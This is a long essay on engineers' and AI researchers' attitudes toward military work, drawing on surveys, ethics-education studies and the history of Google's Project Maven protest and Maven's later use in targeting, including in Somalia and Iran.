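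An essay on engineering education from the Boston radio station WBUR (2025) gives the example of John Rogers, a materials scientist who invented a silicon circuit with the physical properties of human skin. A reporter asked him whether it might help make people immortal, and whether that would be a good thing. Rogers replied that people should think about it, but added, "I'm just an engineer, basically." The answer is modest as well as evasive, since an expert on circuits has no special knowledge of whether people should live for ever. But he was among the first to know what the circuit could do, before the people he left the question to.

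Engineers can enjoy hard problems while knowing who the customer is. Palantir's engineers know that their company sells to armies and intelligence agencies, and *Reflections on Palantir*, a former engineer's memoir, describes the firm's "intellectual grandiosity" and intense competitiveness as a perfect fit for the writer. Many companies have copied Palantir's hard-driving, Marine-like manner, the writer thinks, but few give the same sense of being involved in a rich set of ideas. For such an engineer, the ideas are part of the appeal of a company that others avoid because of its customers.

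### What engineers learn to leave out

Part of the attitude seems to come from engineers' education. In a study published in 2014, the sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students at four American colleges and asked how important they considered their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, the way people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern for these things declined during their education. Public welfare ranked low in their idea of what makes someone a good engineer. A student might therefore give money to refugees and still think that their fate had nothing to do with being good at engineering.

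Cech attributed this partly to a belief that engineering is, and should be, free of politics, and partly to a habit of treating technical skills as separate from and superior to social ones. Both discourage engineers from talking about weapons. An engineer who asks about a military customer in a design meeting seems to be bringing politics into a technical discussion, although the company's decision to accept the customer was at least as political.

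Ideals may fade in people's early twenties whatever they study. But Cech also found that students' concern for public welfare was related to how much their programmes emphasised it, which suggests that teaching matters, unless students who already cared chose those programmes. In *Good Engineering*, Graeff writes that his undergraduates at Olin College of Engineering arrive wanting to make the world better, often with naive ideas about how to do it. He hopes they can keep that wish through four years of equations, prototypes and internships.

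Computing departments now teach more ethics, but little about military work. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, a study of computing students' job searches, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 review of technology ethics syllabi. Just over half of the syllabi covered privacy and surveillance, but none covered military applications. Abdalla and colleagues also read the syllabi of the six universities that supplied most of their respondents, and only one explicitly addressed the moral responsibilities students would have as workers. A student can therefore pass an ethics course after studying a biased algorithm or a corporate scandal, without discussing whether to accept a job at an arms manufacturer.

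More teaching might help, but its effects can fade. Abdalla and colleagues describe a series of studies in which adding an ethics module to a technical course raised first-year students' interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. Their scores dropped between semesters, and another module brought them back to the earlier level. These scores are students' ratings of their own abilities, which may have little connection to what they would do when an employer offered them a contract.

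Large software companies test applicants mainly on programming puzzles and system design, so students who want a job practise those. According to interviews at the University of Colorado Boulder, cited by Abdalla and colleagues, students were hard to interest in ethics partly because they believed employers did not value it. This belief may be unfair to some employers, but a company that never asks about ethical judgement gives applicants no reason to develop it and cannot favour those who have it.

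Palantir makes its politics plain to applicants. Fortune (2023) reported from the World Economic Forum that its chief executive, Alex Karp, told people who disagreed with the company's work, "Don't work here". He suggested that companies like his put off two-thirds of potential employees. This frankness is fairer to objectors than letting them find out who the customers are after they join. It probably also leaves few employees who would question a particular sale, so the lack of protest at such a company is poor evidence of what engineers in general think.

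Engineers may hear that their company has no time for ethical questions. In *Complicit by Design*, Chris recalls an internship at a software start-up whose chief executive sent all staff a memo declaring that they were at war with their biggest competitor. The language came from a well-known piece of management writing in which a "wartime" chief executive breaks the rules to win. Chris argues that this talk corrodes professional ethics. One memo from one start-up is weak evidence, but staff who accept that they are fighting for survival could easily regard a question about the customer's purposes as a delay.

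### Concern without power

Engineers who keep quiet may still have ethical concerns. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports the concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, including people at non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. Participants named their own concerns instead of responding to a fixed list. Their answers ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and military uses and surveillance were among the main subjects.

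Participants often could not act on these concerns. Some were too insecure personally to take risks, and their organisations rewarded other things. An engineer whose right to live in a country depends on the job, for instance, has more to lose from an argument than a citizen with savings. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because these were typically about how people would use the technology, which engineers had little influence over, and less often about its design. A senior engineer can order a team to fix a faulty detector but usually cannot stop the sale of one that works.

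The study cannot show how many engineers have such worries, because people without them are less likely to answer questions about them. It does suggest how a workplace full of worried people could look like one where nobody cares. People tend to stop raising what they cannot change, and a new recruit who never hears the subject mentioned may conclude that it is not part of the job. If so, engineers' belief that the harm is too far from their own module to concern them would partly be a way of coping with a lack of power. Widder and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to teach practitioners to recognise ethical issues, and that they also need help to build the collective power to resolve them.

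Other surveys suggest that this lack of power is common but far from universal. *Who Speaks for Ethics* (2025) reports that, of 123 software practitioners who said their own products had ethical issues, 61% felt their opinions on these issues were valued. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Women were more likely than men to take ethical issues to more senior colleagues. However, the questions covered ethical issues of every kind, and an engineer who can get a privacy setting changed may still have no say over a defence contract.

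IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers used by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half admitted regretting the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. Many of these developers evidently do think about the results of their work but have decided, perhaps sensibly from their own point of view, that speaking up is not worth the consequences.

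Senior people are not always more willing to speak out. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher describes spending several months asking respected people, some known for their concern about AI ethics and safety, to help prevent a military agreement without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Nearly all declined. This is only the researcher's account, and some of those people may have disagreed with the campaign or preferred to work privately. But a junior engineer would have seen only that the most respected people did nothing in public.

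### A culture of argument

The culture that makes military work a dull subject can also produce unusually effective protests. Engineers review each other's code and write design proposals for strangers to criticise. Many companies encourage staff to discuss almost anything on internal mailing lists, and a junior programmer who finds a flaw in a senior colleague's plan expects an answer. An engineer who hears about a military contract can ask about it on the same lists, where someone in another office may know more. Those who object can then use their usual document tools to write a letter together. Google employees organised this way in 2018, and the company later restricted internal discussion.

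In *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, Voss and Ryseff (2022) found some evidence that this openness is distinctive. They work at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, and compared the language of official documents from the Pentagon and Silicon Valley companies. The Pentagon's culture was much more hierarchical. The widest gap was in what they called a sense of duty, while both communities placed similar emphasis on belonging to a close group. Official documents describe the culture that leaders want, which might not match the experience of an engineer with a domineering manager. Still, a company that invites its staff to challenge any idea will have trouble explaining why they shouldn't challenge a contract.

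The same engineers can therefore ignore the uses of their work for years and then argue about them fiercely, often because a use has become specific. Engineers can't do much with a vague concern that somebody might misuse their software, but a news report that a named customer is running it for a named purpose gives them facts to check and a decision to criticise. This may explain why newspaper reports have started so many of these disputes.

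Students' behaviour is similarly mixed. Some have confronted recruiters from companies such as Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, at interviews and career fairs. Others joke about "selling your soul to Lockheed Martin". A writer in The Phoenix News, a student newspaper, considers this habit a sign that engineering students have detached themselves from ethics, but they would not find the joke funny unless they suspected that something was wrong with the job.

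### Cool projects and the battlefield

Surveys are a better guide than anecdotes to how many engineers object to military work and which kinds they object to. The results depend heavily on whom the researchers asked and whether the question mentioned killing.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. They wrote to 3,030 researchers worldwide in September and October 2019, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations, if able to strongly shape advanced AI, to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73. The American public, answering a similar question in 2018, gave it 1.56, one of their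 highest ratings for any institution.

The researchers distinguished between kinds of military work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, which on average they slightly supported. The mild reaction to surveillance is surprising because the same researchers rated preventing mass surveillance among the most important problems in governing AI. They may have imagined agencies spying on foreign armies, not on the public. A majority, 59%, supported Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, and 9% opposed it.

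Zhang and colleagues also asked opponents of research on autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took up such research. Three-quarters said they would avoid working on the project, and 42%, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to. Saying in a questionnaire that one would resign is easier than resigning, and the figure includes people who would only threaten to. More than 3,000 Google employees signed the letter against Maven, but only a small number resigned.

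A survey the following spring from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seemed to give the opposite result. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked AI professionals at American companies whether they generally felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. The two phrases in the title came from respondents, who were asked for the most convincing reasons to do such work and not to do it. The study's main conclusion was that the supposed rift between the technology industry and the Pentagon was not as wide as press coverage implied.

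CSET's results also provide a rough test of whether hard problems attract engineers to military work. When 78 respondents chose personally compelling benefits from a list, "interesting problems" came top, and a smaller majority chose access to unusual resources such as data and computers. Just under half chose civic duty. But when people answered in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding. People may write down the reason they are proudest of but tick the one that would move them. Either way, many seem to be attracted by both interesting problems and the chance to do good.

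The most common drawback respondents cited was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work, and 59% mentioned causing harm when answering in their own words. Respondents who felt positive about Pentagon projects worried more about security clearances and a lack of resources. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) concluded from the survey that many AI experts found the intellectual challenge and the money "too good to pass up". That overstates the findings, since the neutral respondents had expressed no eagerness.

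Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment. They told each respondent about a hypothetical Pentagon contract that their company might bid for, and varied its purpose at random. Some read about software to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, others about augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle. 86% were willing to work on disaster relief for the United States, but only 42% were willing to work on headsets for American troops. These groups had only 21 and 19 people, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant across the experiment. Whether the project was for the United States alone or carried out with allies made no significant difference.

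The experiment largely reconciles the two surveys. People asked a general question about Pentagon funding can imagine work such as weather forecasting, which a question about "lethal autonomous weapons" rules out. The respondents also differed. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from many countries, most of whom had no particular reason to feel loyal to the Pentagon, while CSET's respondents were mostly American citizens working in industry.

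Only 4% of the people CSET wrote to replied. They were similar to the wider group in location, size of employer and type of work, but nobody knows whether they had similar opinions. People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them, perhaps because familiarity removed their fears or because people who disliked the idea never took those jobs. Only 17% of respondents always knew who was funding their projects. Just over half said they had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and most of those meant a past job. According to public contract records, however, 63% currently worked at a company that had held such a contract at some point since 2015. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some contracts may have ended before the respondent arrived, but they suggest that quite a few engineers did not know their employer had the Pentagon as a customer.

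RAND ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), a news site about government contracting, the survey covered 1,178 software engineers, including employees of defence contractors and Silicon Valley companies and graduates of leading computer science departments. Nearly 90% thought force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. About a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Most Silicon Valley engineers who object to building weapons are therefore not pacifists.

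Discomfort depended on how much autonomy the AI had. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, reports that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as auditing payments or helping after natural disasters. CSET notes that RAND asked about comfort with an application, while CSET asked about willingness to work on one. Someone may be glad the army has a good targeting system but not want to build it, so comfort is weak evidence of willingness to do the work.

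RAND's survey had a response rate of about 1%, and *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, the survey's data protection plan, records that two Pentagon offices paid for the survey. Engineers who distrusted the Pentagon might have been less willing to respond, which would make the profession look more favorable toward the Pentagon than it is. The low response rate and the funding do not make the results wrong, and a sponsor trying to recruit engineers has good reason to want accurate ones.

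Personal contact with the armed forces was rare in Silicon Valley. ExecutiveGov reported that less than 2% of respondents there had served, compared with almost 20% at defence contractors. People who argue that engineers have a duty to serve can reasonably see this as a problem, because someone who has never met a soldier may find it hard to picture whom a better weapon would protect. Besides being suspicious of the Pentagon, the engineers had low trust in leaders, even those of their own companies, according to RAND's key findings as reproduced in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a page on the study from the Argentine defence university UNDEF. Such engineers may be reluctant to accept an executive's assurance about how a military customer will behave.

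Marion Hersh of the University of Glasgow asked scientists and engineers more detailed questions about their careers. She circulated a questionnaire widely among British universities and beyond, but received only 15 replies, two-thirds of them from people working at universities. Twelve respondents would avoid some types of employment on ethical grounds, most often military or weapons work. Ten very definitely wanted ethics committees to review projects likely to produce weapons, as they review experiments on people. Such reviews would supply the outside check that the ACM's harm clause lacks. One respondent attributed the appeal of surveillance work to "shiny cup syndrome", scientists' preoccupation with the technical challenge. With so few replies, the survey is useful for its respondents' reasoning but provides almost no evidence of how common their views are.

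All these surveys of working engineers and researchers predate the use of general-purpose models on classified networks, and most predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The invasion may have persuaded some engineers that democracies need better weapons, and the newer contracts may have alarmed others. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with Republicans and Democrats equally in favour. Most of the public therefore shares the objection of engineers who refuse to build fully autonomous weapons, even if it trusts the military more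 than they do.

### Students looking for jobs

More recently, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. To compare what students believed with what they did, they asked about job applications before asking about ethics. Respondents ranked six listed considerations in choosing a job and could add one of their own. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last of the six, at 5.01. Professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture came in between. Almost all respondents attended a university that required some teaching on ethics.

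People can rank pay first and ethics low and still refuse one employer in ten on principle. But the ranking suggests that graduates will put most other things they want ahead of ethical concerns when the two conflict.

The researchers then asked respondents what they thought about their labour being used for military purposes. Of the 90 who were in their final year or had recently graduated, 48% had no concern and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Among men, 58% had no concern, compared with 30% of other respondents, though the researchers treat differences between such small groups as exploratory.

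Some of the unconcerned respondents gave positive reasons. One American wrote that it would be "an honor to serve my country through my work", and another expected military work to feel patriotic and fulfilling. Abdalla and colleagues call such views unsurprising in a country with Hollywood war films and military flyovers at sporting events. That explanation is rather condescending. Films and friends have influenced opponents of military work too, and a view deserves an answer on its merits wherever it came from.

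One other respondent would not rule out applying to a company that supplied cloud services to an army, but would consider that work when deciding whether to accept an offer. Another would feel differently if the company directly developed arms. Their distinction between kinds of contract is much like the one philosophers draw between degrees of complicity. Some students used the replaceability argument, and one sneered at the foreign worker who would take the job.

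Some respondents had applied to a company connected with a practice they had expressed concern about. After seeing examples, only 55% of them said they were now less likely to apply. Across all the issues, about a fifth said that prestige and salary outweighed their ethical concerns, and as many said that such companies were impossible to avoid. One respondent, asked what it would take to reconsider, admitted that more money meant "further compromised morals. Unfortunately".

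Many students were afraid of not finding work. "I literally will take an internship from Satan", one wrote, if the alternative was homelessness. When software engineers were in high demand, Widder (2022) advised them in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* to "vote with our feet", because someone who left over an ethical concern would find another job with little or no loss of pay. Students in the newer survey described fewer vacancies and jobs moving abroad. An essay from the University of Notre Dame quotes an engineering student who had come "wanting to make a difference, in a good way" and found that most of the opportunities she saw were in defence. Refusing military work is a much larger sacrifice for these students than it was for Widder's readers, so their applications are weak evidence that they approve of it.

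Abdalla and colleagues also asked respondents what they believed most graduates in their field thought about military work. Only 17% said that most were concerned, while 30% of respondents were concerned themselves. The researchers infer that students underestimate how many of their peers share their worries, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. Since most respondents were not concerned, even someone who knew everyone's answers would not have said that most were. To measure the error properly, the researchers would have had to ask each student to guess a percentage.

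Students may well underestimate each other's concern, because they see their classmates applying to large companies but do not see their doubts. Speaking up can also seem dangerous. One student who helped with the research asked not to be named in the acknowledgements, for fear that a paper on workplace ethics and politics would damage their career.

Such a mistake can keep objectors silent even when there are enough of them to act together. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 engineers object to a contract, and that each will sign a letter only if they expect at least 20 signatures, because management could easily punish a smaller group. They all sign if they know there are 30 of them, but if each believes there are only 15, nobody signs, and the absence of a letter seems to confirm that few people care. Finding out what their colleagues already think is enough to change this, which is why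 a mailing list or a petition with a visible count of signatures can have a sudden effect.

The student survey is too small to show how often this happens. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through university departments, lecturers and online forums, and such volunteers tend to be more socially engaged than average. The researchers tried to limit this bias by describing the survey as being about students' job preferences. If the volunteers were still more concerned than other students, the true proportion who worry about military work would be below 30%, and an organiser would have fewer potential signatories.

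## Project Maven and its aftermath

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and the company agreed not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, and in 2026 it used Maven to help choose targets in the war on Iran.

### What Google agreed to build

*Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, started Maven in April 2017, and that more than 100 companies attended an industry event about it that October. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) quotes Cukor, Maven's leader, who told an industry audience that nobody sold a ready-made system of the kind the government wanted. The government would have to put one together, he said, and "the only way to do that is with commercial partners alongside us".

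Google's software searched drone video for objects such as vehicles and buildings, labelled them, and flagged the images for an analyst to check. The company described its part as supplying open-source tools, but according to an internal timeline reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), its engineers also kept working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing the software the following June. The engineers planned to begin with detection, classification and limited tracking, and were considering harder problems that the customer had raised.

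Google won its Project Maven work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the contract with the Pentagon. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that neither company could issue a press release without the other's consent, and that the Pentagon would not mention Google without its approval. Subcontracts are common in defence work, but this one also kept Google's name out of the news. Google did not announce the deal, although Black warned that the news would get out anyway and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, was willing to publicise the deal as ordinary cloud computing, but in an email quoted by SiliconANGLE she wanted to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

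Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but earlier company emails gave higher figures. Black had written that Google would get $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million, and that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took the last figure to be the revenue Google expected, but it could also have been the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven, which Google would have had to share with other contractors. Black plainly hoped for more than one small contract, because she described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. The Intercept connects her remark with the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

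Even $250 million a year would have been a small fraction of the more than $110 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2017. Employees cared about the figures mainly as a sign that managers had misled them about where the work was heading.

### How staff found out

Laura Nolan led a data infrastructure team in Google's Dublin office. On Mozilla's podcast *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), she recalls a routine meeting in 2017 where a senior colleague told her that her team would have to help build data centres with no connection to outside networks. When she asked why, he told her about Maven. She feels lucky that he didn't just say it was for reliability. By her account, the planners were discussing an interface that would let an analyst click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' dealings with other people. When she told colleagues, they assumed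 there had been some mistake.

Other employees were already objecting. One of the campaign's leaders, using the pseudonym Kim, told the writer Ben Tarnoff that the dissent began around September 2017 and that at least a dozen teams knew about the project by January. Opponents took their concerns to Greene and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams. When this failed, they described the project on the company's internal social network, and Conger and Cameron broke the story in March 2018. The main source for what happened inside the company's meetings is Kim, who was a campaigner against the project.

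After a strong response to their post, the objectors helped write an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They opened by declaring that Google "should not be in the business of war". They demanded that the company cancel Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Besides objecting on moral grounds, they warned in a passage quoted by VentureBeat that the contract "puts Google's reputation at risk".

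About 100 people signed on the first evening, and the total reached 1,000 in less than a day. One would expect such a jump if many objectors had been waiting to see whether they were alone. At a company-wide meeting the next day, a woman said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice employees had apart from the question session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being allowed to ask was their voice, and that few companies would permit it. Kim concedes that Brin was right about other companies, but nearly everyone thought the answer was tone-deaf, and hundreds more signed that day.

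The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when the New York Times reported on it in early April. The Software Ethics Casebook, a teaching resource, puts the April total at nearly 4,000, and the total had passed 4,000 by June. Alphabet then had about 85,000 employees, so roughly one in twenty signed. Many of the others may never have seen the letter or may have feared for their jobs, so not signing did not necessarily mean disagreeing. But the New York Times report, which Slashdot's *Google Workers Urge CEO To Pull Out of Pentagon AI Project* excerpts, noted that far from all of Google's staff shared the letter's position.

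Over the next two months, employees in the campaign submitted questions about Maven to every company-wide meeting and voted them to the top of the list. One group made mocking pictures about the project every day, and managers began counting them as a measure of discontent. Another group kept a list of people who had resigned.

Management responded with three two-hour meetings, for staff in America, Europe and Asia. Leaders said that ethics was hard and that they were drafting principles, but could not pause the business until they finished. According to Kim, the leaders hoped that some employees would defend the contract, and none did. This is weak evidence that all employees opposed the contract, because a supporter had little to gain by speaking up in front of angry colleagues.

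About a dozen employees resigned, according to contemporary reports, though Tarnoff writes that dozens did. One told Gizmodo, in remarks that Gray repeats, that they had become less and less impressed by how managers listened to people's concerns. Laura Nolan also left after deciding she could not support the work in any way.

### Support from outside

The campaign won support from academics whose expertise Google respected. Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman wrote an open letter, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that urged Google to leave Maven and commit not to develop military technologies. More than 700 academics had signed by 1 June, according to The Intercept, and the total later passed 1,000. The signatories included Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral research of Google's co-founder Larry Page.

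The academics raised an issue that the employees' demands did not cover. They thought Google would betray the trust of people all over the world if it used the personal data it holds about them for one country's military. Google had said only that it was analysing unclassified drone images, and there was no evidence that it had given Maven its users' data. The academics were warning about what a closer partnership might lead to.

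Other technology workers were slower to join the protest. *Tech workers revolt* (Eaves, 2018) reported that a petition asking Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to avoid Pentagon contracts had 199 signatures at the end of April. Google's employees were opposing a specific contract and could question their own managers about it.

### "Non-offensive" work and the case for staying

Google's main defence was that its software was "for non-offensive uses only". It flagged images for people to review and did not fly drones or launch weapons. Greene later wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". That is a reasonable aim, because an analyst who knows people are in a building can warn a commander against bombing it. According to Laura Nolan, some at Google also argued that the company should offer a value-neutral cloud platform and let customers use it more or less as they liked.

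But the same detection can also help a commander decide what to bomb. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology to help analysts interpret drone images and so better target strikes on the Islamic State. "Non-offensive" was therefore a much less accurate description of the operation than of the software's own function. The platform argument did not fit Maven either, because Google's engineers were adapting a product for a known customer.

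Some officials thought leaving the project was the unethical choice. Protesters feared that the images might contribute to a killing, but Robert Work argued in June 2018 that they might also save hundreds of Americans, allies or innocent civilians. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American military officer, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google denied working with the Chinese military. Critics like Dunford found it strange that an American company would do research in China while refusing to help its own country's soldiers.

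A New York Times opinion article similarly argued in May 2018 that Maven served American national security. Kim says the argument failed to persuade people inside Google, even those who did not want to cancel the contract, because so many employees came from other countries, some of which the American military had damaged. That explains why an appeal to patriotism failed, but it does not answer Work's point that withholding a useful tool can also lead to deaths. The protesters' best reply was the general argument for refusal, which is that engineers usually cannot check what an army does with their software.

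### The announcement of 1 June 2018

On 31 May The Intercept published the emails about the $250 million. The next morning Greene told her staff at their weekly meeting that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Google would finish the existing contract, which ran until March 2019.

Non-renewal gave the employees only part of what they wanted, since they had asked for cancellation. A week later, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company "honors its contracts" and would work with the Pentagon to meet its obligations responsibly. Kim wanted Google to admit a mistake and stop at once. An immediate exit would have damaged Google's reputation with its other customers, which may have made non-renewal an easier concession.

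In 2019, Google's engineers were to stop building the detector, but the company kept a limited role in the project. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud service. Walker wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

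### What the AI principles forbade and allowed

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018. It listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
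- surveillance technologies that break internationally accepted norms
- technologies with a purpose that breaks generally recognised principles of human rights or international law

Google expressly kept the right to do other military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Its promise was narrower than what the signatories had asked for, which was a ban on all warfare technology by Google and its contractors.

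It is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that software for finding and labelling objects in drone video does not "directly facilitate" injury. An opponent could have replied that finding a target is a direct step towards hitting it. Google also promised to consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or custom work, a test that would have counted against Maven and in favour of renting out basic computing. Google would interpret its own rules in every case and, like the ACM's harm clause, the principles required no approval from anyone outside the organisation doing the work.

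Google's AI principles seem to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI, the $10 billion contract that Black had hoped Maven would help it win. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports that Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked the necessary security clearances. The missing clearances might have kept Google out anyway, so the decision does not prove that Google lost a contract because of its principles.

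The principles did not stop Google from making money from similar work by other companies. The Intercept (2019) reported in July that Google's venture fund, Gradient Ventures, was backing start-ups that did military and police work, including one whose technology analysed battlefield drone data for the army. Employees complained that this circumvented the company's promise to vet such uses carefully, and said that Google gave the start-ups more than money. The start-ups' products were also close to the one Google's own staff had refused to build, although Google could fairly say that an investor does not design the products of the companies it backs.

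### The end of the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, six years and eight months after making the promise. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) used an archived copy of Google's website to show that all four items were still there on 30 January.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They said Google would still weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with widely accepted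 principles of international law and human rights.

This is much the same case that Work had made in 2018, and someone who thinks democracies need better weapons could accept it as a reason to end the ban on weapons work. It is a poor reason to drop the promise about surveillance, because that promise covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and democracies can defend themselves without violating them. Google may have thought that its general commitment to international law made the specific promise unnecessary, but a spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's questions about weapons and surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken its promise to limit military use of its products.

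Employees could not enforce the old principles because Google had adopted them as company policy and could change them without anyone's consent. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

### Maven after Google

The Pentagon allocated another $100 million to Maven a month after news of the contract broke, while Google's employees were still in dispute over it. In the week that Google withdrew, VentureBeat (2018) reported that the Pentagon planned to expand the programme and set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

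Amazon already ran some of Maven's work on its cloud, and several defence contractors helped train its detectors. Palantir was the most important new supplier. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that Palantir stepped in when Google left. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which shows information from drones, satellites, radar and written reports on one screen and helps officers choose what to strike. Google's engineers had worked on detecting objects in video. Palantir's system combined such detections with other intelligence, which took the programme much further into targeting.

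Shabibi describes how a detection by Maven's software contributed to an attack in October 2019, seven months after Google's contract ended. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. The software detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters. A passenger named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR he was a farm worker on his way home with two friends. The attack killed both friends and tore off his right arm. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The software only flagged an object, which Google had called a non-offensive use, and a person made the decision to attack.

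One attack cannot establish whether Maven made strikes more dangerous to civilians overall. Shabibi therefore compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| Two-year period | Alleged US strikes | Minimum civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
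|---|---|---|---|
| Before Maven | 64 | 25 | 0.39 |
| After Maven | 153 | 79 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the rising number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. Maven might have contributed to both changes by finding more targets and worse ones. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules on strikes. The figures do not support the claim that Maven protected civilians, but they cannot show that it harmed them either. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to draw firm conclusions about Maven's role.

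### Iran and the school in Minab

Maven became far more important in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a total that reached 13,000 after a month. In March the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

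On the first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

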